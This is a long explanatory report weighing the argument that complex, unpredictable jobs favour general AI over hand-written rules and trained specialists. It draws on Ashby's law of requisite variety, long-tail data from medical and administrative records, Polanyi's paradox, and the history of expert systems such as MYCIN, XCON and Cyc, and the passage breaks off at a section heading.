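# Do complex jobs favour general AI over task-specific automation? The arguments for and against

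## The argument and the three kinds of system it compares

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether future automation will consist mostly of general AI, meaning systems that can each do many different kinds of work, or of many separate systems that each do one thing. One argument for general AI starts from the variety of situations that arise in some jobs, which can be illustrated by comparing a traffic light controller with a police officer.

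The traffic-light controller at an ordinary junction has only a few inputs: a clock, some vehicle detectors in the road and a button for pedestrians. An engineer wrote rules for how it should respond to them (if a car is waiting on the side road, and the main road has had its minimum green time, change the lights) and listed a few things it must never do, such as give green to two streams of traffic that cross. The program can run for years on those rules. By contrast, a police officer sent to a shop where two people are shouting may be dealing with a quarrel over a refund, a theft, a couple whose trouble began at home, or someone in a mental health crisis whom the shopkeeper is trying to calm. The officer has to work out which of these it is, often while the situation is changing, without a list of the possibilities and how to respond to each.

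Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, calls variation "parametric" when it is a selection from a known and complete set of possibilities, and "structural" otherwise. A machine on an assembly line can learn to tell square pegs from round and triangular ones, which is parametric variation. His example of structural variation is a whale or a bowl of petunias coming down the line. The traffic controller can respond only to parametric variation. If a lorry sheds its load across the junction, the lights keep cycling because no input represents the spill. Much of the variation the officer meets in the shop is structural.

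### Jobs, tasks and cases

It is easy to confuse jobs, tasks and cases in this argument, so this report distinguishes them. A *job* is what an employer pays one person to do, such as policing, structural engineering or bricklaying. A *task* is a kind of activity within a job, such as taking a witness statement or checking that a beam will bear its load. A *case* is one occasion on which the job requires a response, such as a particular call to a shop or a particular beam. A program that checks beams does one of the engineer's tasks but not the rest of the job. It may also check nearly every beam correctly and still fail on the occasional one with an unusual shape.

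Where one task ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and then faced human opponents, who play differently. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, observes that this could count as one task, or as two tasks with the skill carried over from one to the other. Similarly, if all of policing counted as one task, a machine that did all of it would count as task-specific, and the dispute would be settled merely by definition. The distinction between task-specific and general AI is therefore useful only if tasks are defined fairly narrowly.

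### Three kinds of system

A *hand-specified program* is software whose responses follow from rules that people wrote. The traffic light controller is one.

A *trained specialist* is a system that learned one task, or one family of tasks, from data. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Its designers trained it on proteins whose shapes were already known instead of writing out rules for it to follow. It can predict the shape of a protein that no laboratory has examined, but it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter.

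A *general system* can take on many different tasks, including new ones, with little or no work specific to each. The large language models behind today's chatbots are the closest example, since one model can explain a contract clause, translate it and then write a short computer program. A *task-specific system* is built for one task and would have to be redesigned or retrained for another. The term covers both hand-specified programs and trained specialists.

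These labels mix the question of whether a system's behaviour came from rules or data with the question of how much the system can do. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) builds on a table by Morris and colleagues that grades systems by performance and breadth. The table lists calculator software and compilers (programs that translate code into a form that a machine can run) as narrow systems without AI, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that sends small tasks out to people, as a general one. A system that learns from data can also be narrow. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use the same scheme to classify AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that learned only to play Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "virtuoso" means performance at the 99th percentile of skilled people.

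The remaining combination, a general system made of hand-written rules, was a serious ambition for a long time. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, recalls that the founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s were largely aiming for human-like general intelligence. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, thought that programs for manipulating symbols would achieve it. In a 1960 essay that Langlois quotes, he predicted that in much less than twenty-five years machines would have the technical capability to replace people in every function of an organisation. So "programmed" and "narrow" are different ideas, even if working systems have tended to be both, and showing that rules fail at a job isn't enough to show that only a general system could succeed at it.

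### Generality as a matter of degree

Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes two approaches to building AI. In the *task-based approach*, people optimise each system for its own task. He compares this to electricity, which is a powerful and general technology, but people still had to design a separate way to apply it to each use. In the *generalisation-based approach*, a system uses its experience of other tasks to handle new ones with little or no training on them. His example was GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word in a text and then did very well on many other language tasks without further training. Ordinary software belongs with the task-based approach, and so do the game-playing agents of 2020, which learned their skills through training but were good only at games they had practised at enormous length.

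Ngo treats the two approaches as parts of a spectrum. Goertzel also thinks that real systems have varying degrees of generality. His description of narrow AI suggests a rough way to measure it, by how much people have to reprogram a system to restore its performance after a small change in context or specification. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system masters.

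Some people disagree that generality comes in degrees. The online essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that general intelligence is all or nothing. If so, a job that needs any of it needs all of it. If generality does come in degrees, a job might need only a moderate amount, and a fairly broad specialist system could have enough.

"General" also covers several abilities. In *13 - First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo listed coping with a wide range of environments, picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over weeks or months. He thought they belong together because memorised rules of thumb can be enough in a narrow domain but not under any of these conditions. Jobs need the abilities in different proportions. The call to the shop demands range and quick learning but may be over in an hour, while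 designing a bridge can take two years, with perhaps fewer surprises on any given day.

### The argument in five steps

The argument tends to circulate in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Complex jobs present more kinds of case than anyone can list in advance.
2. A hand-specified program acts well only in the cases that its authors provided for.
3. So hand-specified programs cannot do the whole of these jobs.
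4. Whatever can do the whole of them must be generally intelligent.
5. So where such jobs are worth a lot of money, the economy will favour general AI over task-specific systems.

Simon made an early part of the argument in 1960, when he wrote that people's greatest remaining advantage over machines was their use of the brain as a "flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", together with flexible senses and hands, and legs to take them where they were needed. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) comes closer to the modern version. He argues that domain-specific technologies can make rapid progress on narrow tasks but fail when something unexpected happens, which is where human-like intelligence excels. He counts this as one benefit of replicating human capabilities in machines. Ngo adds that some jobs, such as a chief executive's, draw on too wide a range of information for anyone to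 train a system on them directly.

### Where it can break

Step 2 depends on what "provided for" means. Consider a program that multiplies any two whole numbers of up to eight digits. There are 10^8 choices for each number, so 10^16 possible cases. The programmers looked at a few dozen of these at most, but one short procedure gets them all right. If "provided for" means that the programmers had thought of each specific case, step 2 is false. If it means only that one of their rules handles the case correctly, step 2 is true, and nearly a truism, but step 3 does not follow, because a short program can cover an endless list of cases. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the cases in complex jobs have too little in common for short rules to cover. Multiplication has a structure that a rule can exploit. Whether trouble in shops has such a structure is a question of fact, and the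 answer could easily differ between policing, engineering and construction.

Step 3 is also weaker than it sounds, because of the word "whole". A program might handle four cases in five and pass the rest to a person. If that gets most of the work done, an employer may not much care that the program cannot do all of it.

The biggest jump comes at step 4. The earlier steps concern only hand-specified programs, but the conclusion covers every system that is not general, including trained specialists. A system trained on the records of a hundred thousand police calls might respond sensibly to a call that matches none of them, without anyone having written a rule for it, and still be useless for anything except police calls. Brynjolfsson's claim would close this gap if it is right, since "domain-specific technologies" includes learned systems as well as programmed ones. But it is a much stronger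 claim than step 2, and the difficulty of listing cases in advance does not support it. Supporting it would require evidence about what learned systems do when a case falls outside their data.

Step 4 also assumes that one system has to do the whole job. Perhaps several narrow systems could share it, which is roughly what Eric Drexler proposes for AI in general under the name of AI services. An online essay, *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?*, raises the question of what would be missing if separate narrow models had every capability that general AI promises. In the call to the shop, the missing part is plausibly recognising what kind of trouble this is, which a person or system must do before any narrow model can help. The essay also compares a system that has a thousand specific capabilities and no transfer between them with one that has a hundred capabilities, each of which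 transfers to slightly unfamiliar domains. It suggests that the second system is more powerful only if the transfer can continue from one unfamiliar domain to the next. If the surprises in a job are mostly mild, a wide range of specific capabilities might be enough.

The job itself can also change. Simon saw two ways to cope with an unpredictable environment: make the organism or machine more adaptable, or make the environment simpler. Langlois illustrates this with the crossing of the American continent. Early explorers relied on their adaptable human legs to walk and climb. A steam locomotive cannot do that, so the railway companies altered the ground and laid track. Similarly, if a shop handled all its refunds by post, a police officer would have fewer quarrels at the counter to attend, and nobody would need to build a machine that could settle them.

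Even if steps 1 to 4 hold despite these objections, step 5 does not follow, because it moves from what a system can do to what people will pay for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that generality alone is not enough for a technology to transform society; it must also improve over time, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. Langlois accepts something close to the first three steps, at least for the machines of his day, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that it will still make economic sense to build narrow machines and leave surprises to people.

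His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it. Simon had given an example in which computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, and do both equally well. The computers should then make the investment decisions and the executives should handle the grievances, even though the computers are faster at both.

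That reasoning holds only if computers are scarce, so that using them for grievances leaves less time for investments. Scarcity might matter less with general AI. Ngo remarked to Filan that copying a model is very cheap once it has been trained, and with enough copies a firm could do both kinds of work. But running the copies still costs money, as does fitting a general system to a particular job. Step 5 therefore depends on how the cost per case of a general system compares with the combined cost of narrower systems and the people who would handle what those systems miss.

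## How many situations a set of rules must cover

The first two steps of the argument depend partly on counting. If a complex job presents many more kinds of case than a program has rules, the program will presumably fail. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worked out an exact version of a similar comparison.

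### Ashby's law of requisite variety

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a two-player game played on a table. The first player stands for disturbances from the world and picks a row. The second stands for a regulator, a person or machine that tries to keep things as they should be. The regulator sees the row and then picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible, ideally only the good one.

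For example, suppose a room can be off by any whole number of degrees from 2 too cold to 3 too warm, and the controller has three possible responses. The cells show how far the room ends up from the right temperature.

| Drift | Cool by 2 | Do nothing | Heat by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| +2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| +3 | +1 | +3 | +5 |

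The controller does best if it heats after the two coldest drifts, cools after the two warmest and otherwise does nothing. The room then always ends up at 0 or +1, so six disturbances lead to only two outcomes. The controller can't reduce this to one, because no outcome appears twice in the same column, and so it needs a different response for each disturbance that leads to the same outcome. With three responses, each outcome can cover at most three disturbances, so six disturbances must lead to at least 6/3 = 2 outcomes. To keep the room at exactly 0, the controller would need six responses.

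The general rule is that if a table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and no outcome occurs twice in any column, there must be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Ashby usually measures variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In the example, using base-2 logarithms, this is 2.58 − 1.58 = 1, which is the logarithm of two outcomes. Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety. His simplest illustration is a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in exposure and distance, and who so needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

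The law supports the argument against hand-specified programs much less than it seems to. It seems to support the argument because a job with an enormous variety of situations would need an enormous variety of responses.

### Responses are not rules

A program can have far more responses than rules, as the multiplication example showed. In one of Ashby's exercises, the disturbance D and the response R are whole numbers, the outcome is R − 2D, and the regulator must make the outcome 37. The single rule R = 37 + 2D gives a different, correct response to every whole number D.

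The law's condition that no outcome can occur twice in a column also excludes a lot of ordinary work, because it means that no response can be equally good for two kinds of case. When two people are shouting in a shop, moving them apart may be a sensible first step whether they are arguing about a refund, a theft or their marriage. Ashby allows for this. If the same outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the regulator may be able to do better, and the lower limit falls by log *k*. A tortoise's shell is an extreme example, since it never changes but protects against many kinds of knock and bite. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* offers a bacterium as a counterexample to the slogan that only variety can destroy variety. The bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, but it finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment. Ashby's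 weaker version can probably accommodate the bacterium, but nobody can then use the law to work out how many responses a job needs without first finding out how many cases each response is good for.

The law also limits general systems and people. Ashby says no new device or circuit could overturn it, because it is a fact about how outcomes can be arranged in a table. He also states it in terms of information, saying that a regulator cannot counteract more variety than it can take in. If a city replaced the traffic light controller with a highly capable general AI but kept the same vehicle detectors and lamps, the AI could not detect the lorry's spilled load either. A camera would help, as would a way to warn drivers. The law is therefore a reason to give a system better sensors and more possible actions, which can be done for task-specific systems as well as general ones.

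### Combinations of features

Even if many cases do need different responses, it matters how the differences arise. Suppose the right response to a police call depends on 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone is hurt, whether there is a weapon and whether a child is present. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten minutes per rule, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 87 years to write a rule for each. Ten more features would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024. This combinatorial growth is probably what many people have in mind when they claim that nobody could list all the situations in a job.

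If the features don't interact, however, each one can have its own rule, such as "if anyone is hurt, the officer calls an ambulance". Twenty such rules give the right response to all 1,048,576 combinations. They can also produce 1,048,576 different responses, since each rule either applies or doesn't. So a program that fits on a page can have as much variety as Ashby's law could require.

More rules are needed when features interact. For example, the meaning of a knife in someone's hand depends on whether they are in the street or behind a butcher's counter. If features interact only in pairs, there are 190 pairs, and groups of three add another 1,140. One rule for each feature, pair and trio comes to 1,350 rules, which would be tedious to write but is far fewer than a million. The number approaches a million only if the meaning of each feature can depend on all the others at once. Ashby's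 example of a railway signalman is a partial case of this. Any one train would be easy to handle, but when several arrive together the signalman has to deal with the whole pattern, because letting one through may hold up another.

A large number of combinations is therefore weak evidence that rules will fail. It would be more useful to know how strongly the features interact, which could easily vary between tasks within the same job.

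### Exceptions nobody thought of

All of this assumes that the programmers know which features matter. *Circumscription* (1980), by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, describes what happens when they don't. McCarthy wanted to write down common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic, so that a program could deduce what to do. But even a simple piece of knowledge, such as that a person can cross a river in a rowing boat, needed many conditions. The boat must have unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However long the list is, someone can think of another condition. McCarthy calls this the *qualification problem*. He imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an inventive dunce, who suggests a bridge upstream and then a helicopter. When told the intended answer, the dunce objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

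McCarthy's proposed solution, circumscription, is a formal way of jumping to conclusions. The program has a rule that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and it assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. If it has no reason to believe there is a leak or another obstacle, it concludes that the boat can cross. If it later learns about a leak, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after more premises are added.

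So a program can use a rule without a complete list of its exceptions, which counts against the view that unlisted exceptions make rules useless. But McCarthy says the program's conclusions are only conjectures, which are right if it has taken all the relevant facts into account. The programmers also still have to tell the program that a leak would prevent the crossing.

McCarthy thinks that people have to jump to conclusions too, and many people have set out in boats that leaked. But someone who notices water in the boat can work out what it means for the crossing, even if nobody ever told her about leaks, while a program with no rule connecting water in the boat to sinking will carry on as before. How much this matters in practice depends on how often the unlisted exceptions come up.

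### How the length of the tail changes the answer

Many jobs have a *long tail*, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together common. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a job has a million kinds of case, and programmers write one rule for each kind, starting with the commonest. Suppose also that frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the second commonest kind occurs half as often as the commonest, and the tenth occurs a tenth as often. Then the share of cases that the first N rules cover is

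(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The denominator is about 14.39. For 1,000 rules the numerator is about 7.49, so the rules cover 52% of cases. The table shows coverage for more rules and for steeper declines in frequency.

| Frequency falls as | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules | 100,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank | 52% | 68% | 84% |
| 1/rank^1.5 | 97.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
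| 1/rank^2 | 99.94% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In the first row, each tenfold increase in the number of rules raises coverage by only 16 percentage points, and the later rules are hardly worth writing. The hundred-thousandth rule applies to about one case in 1.4 million, so a police force that received a million calls a year would use it about once every 17 months. In the last row, the first thousand rules cover all but about 6 cases in 10,000.

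All three rows describe a job with a million kinds of case. So even if a job has more kinds of case than anyone could list, a manageable set of rules might cover half of the work or nearly all of it. The argument holds only if the rare kinds of case are numerous and together make up a large share of the work. The percentages also give every case equal weight, but in some work, such as driving, a rare event can kill someone.

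### Counts from real work

Researchers can measure how steep the tail is, at least where computers record the work. Kalankesh, New and colleagues (2014), in *The languages of health in general practice electronic patient records*, analysed 136 million codes that general practices in Salford, in north-west England, recorded between 2003 and 2009. There were 34,200 different codes, each standing for something like a diagnosis, a procedure or a drug. For diagnoses and procedures, the published exponents imply that frequency fell roughly as 1/rank^1.5, as in the middle row of the table. This held only among the rarer codes, so the percentages in that row don't apply directly to these records, and the drug codes didn't follow the pattern at all. Individual practices ranged from about 1/rank^0.9 to about 1/rank^1.8, spanning most of the range between the top and bottom rows. Their patients may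 have differed that much, or their doctors may just have chosen codes differently.

Those codes record the patient's problem and the doctor's action separately. *Medical practices display power law behaviors similar to spoken languages* counts pairs of problem and action, which is closer to Ashby's rows and columns. It covers people managing simulated patients on ventilators and experienced practitioners treating anaemia in patients with kidney failure. Here too, a few pairs were very common and a great many were rare.

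Hospital admissions look more favourable to rules. Kolnes, Hodneland and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing competence needs for doctors in the emergency department duty rosters*, counted the diagnoses in 213,801 emergency admissions to a hospital in Bergen, Norway, over six years. The pattern was stable from year to year, and the frequencies fell roughly exponentially, which in the long run is steeper than any row of the table. Ten diagnoses made up 75% of cardiovascular admissions, and ten made up 66% of injuries, although it took far more than ten to reach 80% of all admissions. However, the chart of all admissions omits the 20% with the rarest diagnoses, which matter most here. Doctors also recorded these diagnoses when patients left, whereas many emergency patients arrive without a clear diagnosis, and a rule for treating a stroke can't be applied until someone has recognised the stroke.

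The number of situations changes again if each case is a patient's whole path through the department. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (Fasolino, 2026) covers 1,754 stays. The log had only six kinds of event, such as triage, a check of vital signs and discharge, but patients went through them in 884 different sequences. The most common sequence accounted for 4.3% of stays and the top ten for 21.3%. It took 519 sequences to cover about 80% of stays, and nearly all of the remaining 365 must have occurred just once. Under the standard Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about equal to the share of cases so far whose kind has appeared only once. For this department, that gives a chance of at least a fifth that the next patient will follow a new sequence.

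Administrative work can be much more uniform. *Navigating Process Mining* (Kovács and Jlidi, 2024) uses a log of 150,370 Italian traffic fines, which tracks each fine from issue to payment, appeal or debt collection. The fines followed only 231 different sequences of events, and the most common sequence accounted for 56,482 fines, or about 38%. Step 1 of the argument, which the emergency department illustrates well, barely applies to this kind of work.

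But 884 sequences don't require 884 rules. Many of them differ only in how often staff checked a patient's vital signs, and a single instruction to keep checking until the patient is stable could produce all of those. Fasolino's software generated a flow diagram with 18 transitions that can reproduce all 1,754 stays, but the diagram also permits sequences that never happened. Nor does it help a nurse decide what a particular patient needs next, and most of the skill in the work lies in those decisions.

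The number of kinds of case also depends on how finely someone describes them. Wil van der Aalst's *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining* (2020) reports that 20% of the sequences of activities in a process often account for 80% of the cases, but that in larger processes most cases can be unique. In one illustration, all 14,992 cases are different. Removing the infrequent activities from the data leaves 20 sequences, and the four most common cover 80% of the cases. This removal is reasonable if the activities don't affect what anyone should do, but dangerous if one of them records an allergic reaction. For writing rules, two cases count as the same kind if the same response suits both. Judging whether it does can take as much knowledge of the job as writing the rules.

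Van der Aalst suggests leaving the rarest work to people, partly because it happens too rarely for anyone to learn from the data how people do it. He was judging the automation of 2020, and his argument applies less to a system that can learn a task from very few examples. His suggestion also leaves open how much it costs to hand the rare cases to people.

These counts come from medicine and office work, where information systems log the steps. They don't show how heavy the tail is in policing, engineering or construction. A police log, for example, may record that an officer attended a call but little of what the officer noticed or said.

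### Making the cases fewer

Employers can also simplify the environment, as Simon suggested. Ashby contrasts a fencer without armour, who needs a lot of information and many different moves to parry each attack, with a tortoise, whose shell lets it manage with hardly any of either. Like the shell, simplifying a workplace reduces the variety of the disturbances, in terms of Ashby's law, so a machine with few responses can cope.

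Factories are the most familiar example. A manufacturer can hold each part in the same position, reject parts of the wrong size before they reach the machine, and keep out the weather and the public. These controls also keep unexpected objects, such as Langlois's whale, off the assembly line. A robot arm that repeats a few fixed movements can then do work that might otherwise require eyesight and judgement. Some builders use the same strategy when they make parts of a house indoors and assemble them on site.

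Railways apply this approach over hundreds of miles. The track in Langlois's example also removes the need to steer, and fences keep most people and animals out of the way. Signals divide the line into sections and normally let only one train into each at a time, so drivers don't have to judge how far away the next train is. Keeping trains in separate sections also reduces the interactions that make the signalman's job hard, because those trains can't collide.

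Some of the variety comes from the organisation itself, so it is easier to remove. Van der Aalst attributes part of the variation in office processes to repeated work, data-entry problems and miscommunication. Fasolino proposes four standard pathways for the emergency department, based on how urgent the patient's condition is. The aim is to reduce the 884 sequences to fewer than 50, with the ten most common covering 80% of stays, but Fasolino doesn't report a trial. The pathways deliberately let care vary with the patient's condition, and better coordination won't reduce the number of conditions patients can have.

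The number of cases in a job thus depends partly on how people have arranged the work, and a list that is impossibly long today may be manageable after a redesign. But a redesign requires control over the place where the work happens, and enough work there to repay the expense. A railway company owns its line and can run thousands of trains over it, whereas the police have to go to shops, homes and streets that belong to other people, often because the usual arrangements there have just failed.

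## Whether skilled work can be written down as rules

Even if a police force could reduce its calls to a short list of types, somebody would still have to write down what a good officer does about each type, and good officers may not be able to explain it. An officer might walk into a shop where two people are shouting and sense within seconds that one is afraid of the other, but be able to explain how she knew only by saying that something felt wrong.

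### Polanyi's paradox

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Skill that people have but cannot fully put into words is usually called *tacit knowledge*. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, for example, but few could describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do it.

Tacit knowledge also turns up in work that engineers designed from start to finish. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work*, Piore describes what he saw when factories brought in new equipment. The engineers who designed a machine, or the firm that sold it, usually installed and ran it at first, then handed it over to workers with less formal education. Those workers developed their own understanding of the machine and often altered it to make it easier to run, but they had great trouble explaining what they were doing. Their knowledge also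 kept growing. Piore mentions a Swedish ironworks at Horndal where productivity rose by an average of 2% a year for 15 years, or about 35% in total, with no new capital. A full written record of the work in the first year would have missed whatever the workers learned later.

In a 2014 paper, the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the effect of tacit knowledge on automation. Programmers have to spell out each step of a task, which they can't do if nobody can say how the task is done. The philosopher John Danaher points out, in an essay for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, that this is a constraint and not really a paradox. Autor saw two ways round it, which were to simplify the environment, as Simon had suggested, or to let a machine infer its own rules from examples. He thought both had achieved less than enthusiasts claimed, and he expected people to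 keep some advantages over machines.

Piore takes Autor to mean that machines will never fully replace people who have tacit knowledge, while Danaher thinks he means only the foreseeable future. Piore's reading doesn't support the argument for general AI, because if only people can have tacit knowledge, a general system can't do these jobs either.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if people don't understand the rules well enough to put them into code. They also divide tasks into manual and cognitive ones, which gives four categories. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine manual work, and much of bookkeeping is routine cognitive work. Their nonroutine examples include driving through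 city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, both of which most adults find easy.

In their model, the economy's output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. The formula adds computers to routine workers because either can do the routine tasks. It multiplies the result by non-routine labour, so more routine work makes each non-routine worker more productive. As computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls with their price, and pay for non-routine work rises relative to it. If β is one half, each 1% fall in the price of computers raises that relative pay by about 2%. So firms buy programs for the tasks that rules can cover and pay people for the rest, which is also what Langlois expected.

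By definition, rule-following programs can do only routine tasks. The empirical question is whether the tasks that look routine on other grounds are the ones people stopped doing once computers arrived. To answer it, the three economists combined employment data from 1960 to 1998 with the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations. They chose five ratings to represent different kinds of task. The need to meet set limits, tolerances or standards represented routine cognitive work, and responsibility for direction, control and planning represented one kind of non-routine cognitive work. They converted each rating to a percentile of its 1960 distribution, so the 1960 average was 50.

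Between 1970 and 1998, the average for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points and the average for routine manual tasks fell by 4.3. The averages for non-routine analytic and interactive tasks rose by 6.8 and 11.5 points. These shifts occurred mostly in industries that computerised quickly, and those industries showed no clear shift in the 1960s, before computers were common. The economists estimate that the model can explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998.

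The economists also checked whether industries with more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers. Industries with a routine share ten percentage points higher tended to rank 19 percentile points higher in computer use in 1997. But the routine share accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between industries, and some of the ratings are rough proxies. They measured routine manual work by finger dexterity, which a surgeon presumably needs as much as an assembler does.

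This is fairly good evidence that hand-written programs took over rule-based work in the late twentieth century. We can infer little from it about whether the remaining work needs general intelligence, because machines that learn from data had hardly entered workplaces. Autor and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that neural networks were being developed but had played little part in the computer revolution by then.

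### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

AI researchers tested the limits of written rules more directly. From the 1970s they built *expert systems*, programs that hold an expert's knowledge as a set of if-then rules. A toy version for checking computer orders might have three:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If the order has more circuit boards than the cabinets have slots, add a cabinet.
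3. If a cabinet has no power supply, add a power supply.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose only cabinet is full. Rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. The controller is a circuit board and has no slot to go in, so rule 2 applies and the program adds a cabinet. The new cabinet has no power supply, so rule 3 applies and the program adds one. After that no rule applies, and the program stops. Nobody wrote a rule that a disk drive can require an extra power supply, but the program reached that result by combining three simpler rules. Expert systems were attractive largely because people could add knowledge in small pieces like this without planning the whole sequence of steps.

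MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, worked backwards. It started from a possible conclusion, such as that a particular bacterium was causing the infection, looked for rules that would support it, and prompted the doctor for the facts that those rules required. Because medical evidence is rarely conclusive, each rule also carried a number for how strongly it supported its conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as

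a + b(1 − a)

so that 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. Few doctors think of a diagnosis as 0.6 certain, so the number was probably a rough guess at a judgement that they made without any numbers at all.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN, a program built from a few hundred written rules, on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists in infectious disease judged the treatments chosen by MYCIN and by several people, including five members of Stanford's medical faculty, without knowing which came from the program. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable in 65% of judgements, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members. Ten cases is a small sample, and the gap between MYCIN and the best faculty member comes to two judgements out of 80. Still, the written rules had at least matched specialists at something that takes years to learn. The judges also rejected more than a third of the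 best faculty member's choices, so experts didn't share a single body of knowledge to write down.

Doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine care, so evidence of how such a system fares over years of use comes instead from a computer manufacturer.

### R1/XCON at Digital Equipment

Customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) could choose their own components, and some of their orders left out something essential or combined parts that wouldn't work together. DEC had tried and failed to automate the checking with conventional programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built an expert system called R1, which DEC renamed XCON. McDermott wrote in *The Formative Years* that a typical computer had about 90 components. The program corrected each order and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together.

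*R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, reports that the version that arrived in 1980 had about 750 rules and could configure many of the orders, but wasn't yet dependable. It had 1,000 rules about a year later and 2,500 by about 1984. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the number at 6,200, which was very large for the time. *AI memories*, an analyst's recollections of the software business, describes hundreds of rules as straightforward for a good product and thousands as a real test.

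XCON worked well. It had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The savings came partly from faster assembly and partly from avoiding technicians' mistakes, for which DEC had been compensating customers with free parts. If the accuracy figure applies to all 80,000 orders, though, 1,600 to 4,000 were still wrong.

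The rules also needed constant maintenance. Soloway et al. report that about half of them (some 3,100) changed every year, which is about 12 every working day. Any comparison of costs has to include maintenance, which Polit thinks is probably the largest expense of an expert system. DEC first gave the work to engineers who mostly had no expertise in AI and didn't know the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. The company later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

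Early on, people hoped that rule-based programs would be easy to extend, because each rule is a separate piece. By 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language. A likely reason is that rules interact. A program with 750 rules has about 281,000 pairs of rules, and one with 6,200 has about 19.2 million. Most pairs don't interact, but anyone who changes a rule has to know which ones do.

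### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems called the slow work of getting rules out of experts the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. A "knowledge engineer" interviews an expert, turns the answers into rules, runs the program on real cases and shows the expert where it went wrong. The expert explains the mistakes, the engineer revises the rules, and they repeat the process. Every rule takes time from two people whose skills are scarce. Polit adds that builders often understand the problem properly only at this stage, and may then have to redesign the system or redefine the task. Experts may also disagree, as DEC's sometimes did about the best way to configure a computer.

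This method partly avoids Polanyi's problem, because experts can often say what is wrong with a particular answer even when they couldn't have stated the rule beforehand. The method stops working when the expert can say only that the answer looks wrong.

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, tried to get through the bottleneck by having people write the knowledge down by hand. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to record common sense, which experts rarely mention because everybody has it. For example, people can't be in two places at once, and a glass of water should stay upright. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it could read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself, so the handwritten stage would be temporary. The project eventually accumulated about 30 million statements, which took around $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or about eight minutes of work per statement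 at 2,000 hours a year.

Cyc never became able to learn on its own. By the time Lenat died in 2023, his company had found some commercial uses for the system but had not built anything like the general intelligence he was aiming for. Some AI researchers still want a resource like it, partly because people can inspect and verify written statements.

### What went wrong with the rules

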